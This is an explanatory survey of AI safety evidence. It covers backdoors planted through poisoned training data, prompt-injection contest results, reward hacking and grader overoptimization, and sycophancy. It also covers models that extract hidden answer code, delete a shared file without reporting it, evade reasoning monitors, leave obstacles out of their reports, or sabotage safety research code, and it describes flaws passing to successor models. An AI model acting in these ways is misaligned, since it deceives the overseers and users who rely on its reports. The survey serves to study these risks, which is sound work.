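The experiments leave several questions open. The largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones, and a backdoor that produces gibberish is simpler than one that makes an agent do subtle harm. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But the number of planted documents also mattered more than their percentage when the researchers used further training to give a finished model a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. A successor trained on the open web will face the same risk unless its developers find and remove the planted documents.

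### How often attacks succeed

The best public figures on prompt injection come from contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

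In a contest involving 13 models, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 0.5% of the time and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked 8.5% of the time. Models that scored higher on a test of difficult science questions were slightly harder to hijack, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks on Gemini worked almost twice as often as attacks on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

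In 2025, The Decoder reported that an earlier challenge by the UK institute and Gray Swan had similarly found little connection between a model's security and its size, ability or length of reasoning. Instructions hidden in documents and web pages worked nearly five times as often as direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OpenAI's own results. GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content.

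A low success rate per attempt can still be dangerous if an attacker can try again. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, in The Decoder, reports that on another Gray Swan test a single strong attack got through Claude Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time, while ten attempts got through 33.6% of the time and a hundred 63%. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded 99% of the time. The model must therefore have been very hard to mislead in some situations and much easier in others.

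In December 2026, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures how often at least one of up to 15 attacks succeeds. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with slightly higher rates for Anthropic's models. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

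| Test | What the rate measures | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Successes per attempt | About 1.5% | About 6.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, March 2026 | Successes per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker, December 2026 | At least one success in up to 15 attacks | 2.3% | 94.3% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. If attempts were independent, a rate of 0.5% per attempt would become 7% over 15 attempts, and 8.5% would become 74%. The tests also use different attacks and scenarios. In the 2026 contest, attackers could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers often don't have that information.

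A developer's results can change a lot from one generation of models to the next. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to hijack in the 2026 contest, but two Gemini 4 models came first in the December tracker. As with Gemini's gains on image tests, native training can't explain the difference. By OpenAI's own assessment, GPT-6 Astra is also significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

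Resistance to jailbreaks varies just as widely among leading models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of making each of four models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest.

### Whether developers can prevent it

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they largely have with SQL injection attacks on databases, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It advised them to limit the damage from successful attacks. The same month, OpenAI wrote that the problem would probably never be fully solved and compared it to scams aimed at people. These are expert judgements about systems built like today's, and they don't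 prove that every future design will have the flaw.

Some researchers are trying to add the missing boundary between instructions and documents. Egor Zverev and colleagues (2025) changed the network so that the same word produces one vector in an instruction and a different one in a document. Their models became better at keeping the two apart, but the network still had to learn what the difference meant.

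Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) enforce the boundary outside the network, in a system called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks actions that break a security policy. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an agent without this protection.

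In such a system, an e-mail can't add a step to the plan, however persuasive it is. But it can still contain a false invoice number, which the agent may copy into a payment. The design also works poorly when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, as in "do what my manager asks in this e-mail". It removes one cause of the flaw, but a successor would still have to judge which sources to believe.

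Images and sound give attackers more ways to mislead a model. Pixel values, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts, so a person checking the input may not see a harmful change. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In the 2026 contest, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer by looking at screenshots, compared with 8.9% when it used tools through text. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded more often with screenshots (1.1% compared with 0.6%), but the other models tested both ways were more vulnerable with text.

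People also allow more capable systems to do more. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that an agent risks leaking private data when it can read that data, takes in untrusted material and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak. A chatbot can often work without one of them, but an AGI that did an office assistant's job would usually need all three.

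## Does training by reward correct flaws or add new ones?

An agent can act against its user's wishes even when nobody is attacking it, if its training rewarded the wrong behaviour. Developers now depend heavily on training by reward. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, many of the recent gains in reasoning came from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

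However, developers can't directly reward what they want, so they reward a measure of it. A model can get better at the measure without getting better at the task. For example, tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing. Any reward that doesn't fully match its purpose can cause a similar problem.

### When the grade and the goal come apart

To study this effect, researchers need to know the true quality of a model's answers throughout training, but collecting that many human ratings would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality. They had it choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then trained a language model to get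 high scores from a small reward model, and scored the same answers with the large one.

At first, both scores rose. Later the grade kept rising while the true score fell. With reinforcement learning, the true score followed this curve:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *R* is the improvement over the starting model, and *d* is the square root of the divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model's probabilities from their starting values. The researchers fitted α and β to the results. A high α means training improves the answers quickly at first, and a high β means the grader's errors soon start to reduce the gains.

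The curve peaks where its slope, α − β log *d* − β, is zero. This gives

*d* = e^(α/β − 1)

and an improvement of β*d* at that point. All of the improvement is gone when *d* is e (about 2.7) times as large. The table uses made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.4, and assumes that the grade rises in a straight line, which is roughly what the researchers saw later in training.

| *d* | Divergence (*d*²) | Grade | True quality |
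|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 (the peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 225 | 15.0 | −1.2 |

A developer who saw only the grade would have no reason to stop at 4.5. The model has changed little by then. Over a 200-token answer, a divergence of 20 means that the trained model gives each token it writes about 10% more probability, on average, than the starting model did.

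Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep giving higher grades to longer answers, well past the length anyone would want to read. Random error in the grades can't explain the fall. Suppose a grade is the true quality plus some luck, and quality has four times the variance of luck. An answer graded 10 points above average will then be about 8 points better than average. The grade is too high, but a higher grade still means a better answer.

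Larger reward models had a lower β, which moves the peak further out, and more comparisons also helped. A penalty on divergence, the usual safeguard, worked no better than stopping the training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Developers can also train a new reward model on new ratings collected as the model changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that *k* rounds of this add β*d* log *k* to the true score. With the constants in the table, four rounds would make the peak four times as high and four times as far out. The formula must fail after some number of rounds, but they didn't determine how many.

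Comparisons that developers collect in advance are worth less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence that the developer allows. If *K* is much larger than log *M*, training risks exploiting the grader's errors. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so it doubles the divergence that the data can support but raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth. Their proof assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing which answers are good, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from new ratings during training.

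A larger language model did not avoid the problem. Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the true score peaked at almost the same divergence in both. Two small models can't establish a trend, and the researchers cautioned that their formulas might no longer hold once models can deliberately manipulate the grader.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits results from methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Another formula fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the curve's exact shape.

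A grader can also be an ordinary program. It won't share a learned grader's bias toward long answers, but it checks only part of what the developer wants. If a test suite tries a function on 20 inputs, a model can pass by storing the 20 expected outputs. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and others that, apart from trivial cases, a measure is safe from gaming only if it ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true goal. Few practical measures could meet that condition. A measure that fails it has a loophole, but the model may not find it during training.

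### Rewarding agreement

Training on human ratings can reward models for agreeing with users, because people like to hear that they are right. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. Human raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. But the researchers also found sycophancy in a model before its reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be the only cause.

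OpenAI accidentally demonstrated the effect in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users. It later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the reward that limited sycophancy.

OpenAI then used a reward to correct sycophancy in GPT-5, scoring answers for it and including the score in training. On OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-4o had scored 0.145 and the ordinary version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. OpenAI reported these figures for its own models, and a test that resembles the training reward may exaggerate the gain.

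Other developers' models were still sycophantic. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Claude models regularly showed sycophancy and sometimes confirmed users' delusions, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a sycophancy rate of 17.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in November 2026. The tests differ too much to show an industry-wide trend.

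### Passing the test without doing the task

Unlike sycophancy, which exploits people's preferences, reward hacking usually exploits a program or a badly specified task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the same models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users didn't want them. Understanding instructions better would therefore not have been enough to prevent the cheating.

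The evidence that reinforcement learning causes cheating is good but not uniform. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the function that scores the result. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate of taking shortcuts, 13.9%. It has the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, which cheated less, but its post-training consisted only of reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut, even though Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, so the method doesn't always produce cheating at a rate this test can detect.

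For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit to try to create the flaw on purpose, but reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the group had expected. It suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another. In separate experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily.

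Such habits can spread well beyond the original task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), Anthropic researchers first trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own training. Once the model began to cheat successfully, it also did worse on all six tests of harmful behaviour. In one, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. A comparison model trained on the same tasks, with cheating discouraged, showed no rise in harmful behaviour.

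The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated almost every time, but the spread to other harmful behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. What a model learns from a reward therefore seems to depend partly on how training presents the rewarded behaviour. The documents about cheating make the experiment somewhat artificial, but *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found a similar spread without reinforcement learning. Models trained on examples of minor hacks became more willing to commit hacks that required causing serious harm and evading oversight.

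### Three time horizons for one model

Reward hacking also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass.

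The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting every attempt as a failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, so the highest figure is probably misleading.

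METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also catch worse misbehavior. But METR said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehavior, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

### Low cheating rates and dissatisfied users

Five months later, OpenAI released models that seem to cheat much less. Gray Swan's reward-hacking test runs 20 models through 25 scenarios. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

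The rates in the table come from Gray Swan and, for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from iAfrica.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the scenarios, so a model that scores 4% could be cheating occasionally in many of them or every time in one.

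*CheatBench* (2026), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports more cheating. It covers ten categories, including software, mathematical research and sycophancy, and predates GPT-6.2. IT Brew lists rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, the next lowest, and 75% or more for models from Google, DeepSeek and xAI. CheatBench counts a software engineering task as cheating if the model cheated in any attempt, which raises the rates. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less often than Grok in both tests, but neither test supports a single figure for how often models cheat in general.

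GPT-6.2 Astra got mixed reviews despite its low rate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in his newsletter thezvi, wrote that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He also found that it was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, and that it tended to do more than it was asked. He quotes the media company Every as saying that nobody there who tried the model switched back to it. Other users, especially those working on mathematics, praised it. These are opinions from people who chose to comment, not a measurement. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also conceded that the new models needed more work to be "nice to work with".

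The review and the test can both be right because they cover different failures. Gray Swan plants opportunities to cheat and counts how often a model takes them. A model can take none of them and still misjudge a request. If a manager asks it to tidy up a report and it also rewrites the conclusions, it hasn't broken a rule or fooled a scoring program, but the manager has to undo the changes.

Another result in the same review fits this explanation. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave Astra 37.6% on its alignment test, four times the previous best score, largely because Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. Respecting a clear boundary is easier to reward than recognising an unstated wish. If an AI grader replaces the user in training, a model can learn what the grader rewards and still misjudge what people want. A test of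 planted shortcuts wouldn't detect this problem.

User complaints from before Astra's release show a similar imbalance, with many more about agents doing too much than about agents cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and used a language model to label them, which classed 43.4% as overeagerness, 9.1% as sycophancy and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody verified the reports, and users may not notice a well-hidden hack.

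The 0.8% may also be too low. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This is close to the situation METR warned about, in which a low rate of detected misbehaviour is harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that Astra behaved well for Gray Swan only because it recognised a test.

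### Which successors keep the cause

Reward training acts on what a system produces, however the network computes it, so a recurrent network, a diffusion model or a hybrid will have the same incentive to exploit a faulty grader as a transformer. The problem is also older than language models. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand from 2017 that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't.

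Training on images and sound doesn't remove the incentive to cheat either. On Gray Swan's test, the rates for Google's natively multimodal Gemini models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Images can also provide new ways to cheat. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering instead of building the 3D model.

A successor could keep the flaw even without reward training if it searches for the answer or plan with the highest predicted score. Gao and colleagues also tested this kind of search by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted score. The search didn't change the language model, yet the true score again rose and then fell as they considered more answers. A system that only imitates text would avoid both reward training and search, but its developers would give up most of the recent gains in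 reasoning, and it could still learn sycophancy from the text it imitates.

If an AGI or a superintelligence is trained by reward, the size of the problem will depend on how well its developers can measure what they want. They can fix the loopholes they find and penalise the cheating they detect. But that penalty is also an imperfect measure, because a system can avoid it by hiding its cheating instead of stopping. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's authors, told IT Brew that models may already be learning to evade their monitors through training, a danger that had been mostly theoretical until recently.

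## Do models pass their flaws to the models they help to train?

A model that learns to hide its cheating could affect more than its own users, because developers use existing models to build new ones. A flaw can then pass from one particular model to another, by at least five routes:

| Route | What the older model supplies | What may pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Its parameters, which developers train further | Anything that the further training leaves unchanged |
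| Distillation | Its answers, or its probabilities for each token | Habits and errors as well as skills |
| Synthetic text | Articles, dialogues or exercises for the training data | False claims and gaps in coverage |
| Grades | Judgements that serve as rewards | The grader's preferences and blind spots |
| Research code | Training programs, tests and data filters | Bugs, and failures that its tests don't cover |

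A model passes on its flaws most directly when developers use its weights as the starting point for a new model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice exam. The models included Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which handles only text, and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which Meta built by adding vision to the 70B model. When both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 97% of the time, while random picks among three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Adding vision left most of the model's errors on written questions in place.

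### Training on a predecessor's text

Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist at City St George's, University of London, argued in 2025 that text written by models copies and amplifies existing errors, so new models inherit the weaknesses of old ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues presented the best-known evidence for this kind of decline, which they call model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Over several generations of training on model-generated data, models first lose rare content and later produce output with little variety.

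A bell curve shows how this can happen even if nobody makes a mistake:

1. Draw 100 numbers from the curve.
2. Fit a new bell curve to those numbers.
3. Discard the numbers, draw 100 more from the new curve, and repeat.

The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. Its variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own average. Because numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true one, the result is slightly too small, by a factor of 99/100 on average. With *n* numbers per generation, the expected variance after *k* generations is

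(1 − 1/*n*)^*k* × the original variance

For *n* = 100 and *k* = 100, this is 37% of the original. Suppose the curve describes people's heights, with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. At first, about one person in 44 is taller than 190 cm. If the variance falls to 37% and the average stays the same, only about one in 2,100 is that tall.

Shumailov and colleagues used a slightly different formula, which divides by 99 instead of 100 and so keeps the expected variance constant. They proved that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. To see how both can be true, suppose the variance is equally likely to rise or fall by half at each step. The average change is zero, but one rise and one fall leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the original variance. Over many steps, the variance shrinks in nearly all chains, but the few where it grows keep the average constant.

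Rare facts can vanish faster than common ones. If one text in 1,000 mentions a fact, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it. If the sample misses it, later generations of models can't recover the fact from that sample.

Both effects weaken as the samples get larger. With 10,000 numbers per generation, the expected variance falls by only 1% in 100 generations. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) concludes that collapse could be very slow in practice if the fitting method is close to ideal.

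Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model's prediction is spread across. The model trained on real articles scored 34, and later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, the decline was minor.

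### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

Developers usually keep their old data, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both replacing the data in each generation and adding to it. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The models got worse with each generation when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but their error stayed level or fell when the generated stories were added to the earlier ones.

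They also proved a version of this result for a much simpler model, which fits a straight line to noisy data. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error. If data accumulate, generation *i* trains on *i* batches, so the newest batch has a weight of about 1/*i* and adds about 1/*i*² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In a third scheme, each generation trains on *i* batches that all come from the latest model. The contributions are then 1/*i*, and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

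| Generations | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.6 |

(Approximate error, where 1 is the error after one generation.)

The experiments have limits. The language models never trained on human text, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories. In a test with pictures of faces, quality declined slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

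The dispute continued into 2026. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) treats accumulation as stable in the long run, but *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who think it only delays collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow.

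Nobody in the dispute recommends discarding the human data, and part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a model has avoided collapse if its error stays below some limit, however many generations follow. Such a model can still be worse than one trained on the same amount of human text.

Leading models have kept improving as generated text has spread across the web, so there has been no general collapse. Losses in rare material would be harder to notice because they barely affect average scores. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* reports an argument that languages with little text online may be affected earlier and more severely than English.

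### How a habit reached GPT-5.5

A predecessor's text can also make a habit more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI later found that two thirds of the mentions came from an optional "Nerdy" personality that produced only 2.5% of responses. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward used to train that personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

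The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality, as mentions rose during training by almost the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's rewarded answers as training examples, which strengthens the habit in the next round of training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. When OpenAI searched the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

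This is good but inconclusive evidence that the training examples passed on the habit. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI doesn't report training a copy without the creature examples, which would have separated the two explanations.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples containing words such as "goblin". A word filter can find mentions of goblins, but no particular word identifies sycophancy or false confidence.

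### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Models can pass on some traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained something other than numbers, then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on the rest. After this training, the student answered "owl" more often when asked for its favourite animal.

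*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a model that also processes images. When asked which animal it loved, the original model named a cat 8% of the time. Students of a cat-loving teacher did so 42% of the time, and students of a cat-hating teacher did so 39% of the time. The teachers' numbers apparently passed on the topic of cats more than the attitude to them, although attitude made a clear difference for the colour crimson.

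Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters, and training then moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be the matrix that converts small changes in parameters into changes in output. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by *J*Δ. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters by

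η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this move and the teacher's is η|*J*Δ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or at right angles to it, but never away from it. This holds for any inputs, including lists of numbers.

The proof requires the two models to share a starting point, because otherwise the same *J* doesn't describe both. It also covers only a single training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) both point out that it doesn't guarantee what happens over the many steps of real training.

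*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a small experiment that comes close to the theorem's conditions. A network learns to recognise handwritten digits, but it also has extra outputs that its training ignores. A student with the same starting parameters then learns to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student becomes better at recognising digits, although its training included no images of them.

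In language models, researchers have found many cases where transfer fails:

- **A different base model.** A love of owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in the original study.
- **Altered data.** Shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing text destroys the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).
- **Some traits.** Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs in one Qwen model. They think the student learns to add a fixed vector to its internal activity. Adding the vectors for these four animals directly didn't change the model's preferences either.
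- **A different context.** Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had one student mention wolves in 50.4% of answers when the prompt began with the same instructions as in training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect vanished when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of the small added set that LoRA uses. They concluded that it is a fragile by-product of that method. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when training every parameter of a model with 160 million. They also found weak transfer between models that didn't share starting weights:

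| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison model | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The rise is in the probability that a model names the animal, compared with models trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. Shared weights therefore don't seem necessary for the effect, but they make it much stronger. This means the risk is greater when a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a closely related one.

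Models can pass on more serious traits than a fondness for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher so that it always tried to cheat at computer chess. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Useful skills can pass in the same way. Another teacher had learned to count letters, and a student trained on its answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on that task.

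A natively multimodal successor could pick up such traits from text and show them in pictures. Amjith and colleagues found that training on numbers changed how 53 of 56 student models represented unrelated images. An image generator drew cats more often when it used a student with the cat trait to process its prompts. Students that had learned a colour or an art style barely affected the pictures.

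### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one model to check or grade another. Suppose a new model gets 10% of its answers wrong. If the checker misses one in ten of those mistakes, 1% of all the answers are wrong but still get through. If it misses six in ten because it makes the same mistakes itself, that rises to 6% of all the answers. In training, the new model would be rewarded for each of those errors.

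A figure of 60% is realistic for some tests. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected by chance. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and accurate models agreed more often even when they shared neither.

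Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They measured similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. More capable models scored higher, and early results suggested that using another architecture, such as Mamba, might not be enough to make them differ.

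Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests. If the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one, and the researchers will count it as a shared mistake. Models may also agree because they learned from the same web pages, not because one taught another. Whatever its cause, the agreement affects how models judge each other. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine models they tested as judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

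Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers on one test. Six such judges are then worth about 1.9, which matches the paper's own estimate. Adding five open models, which made somewhat different mistakes, raised the total to 3.8.

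In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the others outvoted it too often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts, where the errors of three leading chatbots had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

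### Models that build and repair their successors

Models also write much of the software that produces new models. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the company's merged code in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings made by its own models. These figures don't measure how many flaws reach new models this way, but the risk is plausible because the model that Anthropic had trained to cheat also sometimes tried to sabotage code for safety research.

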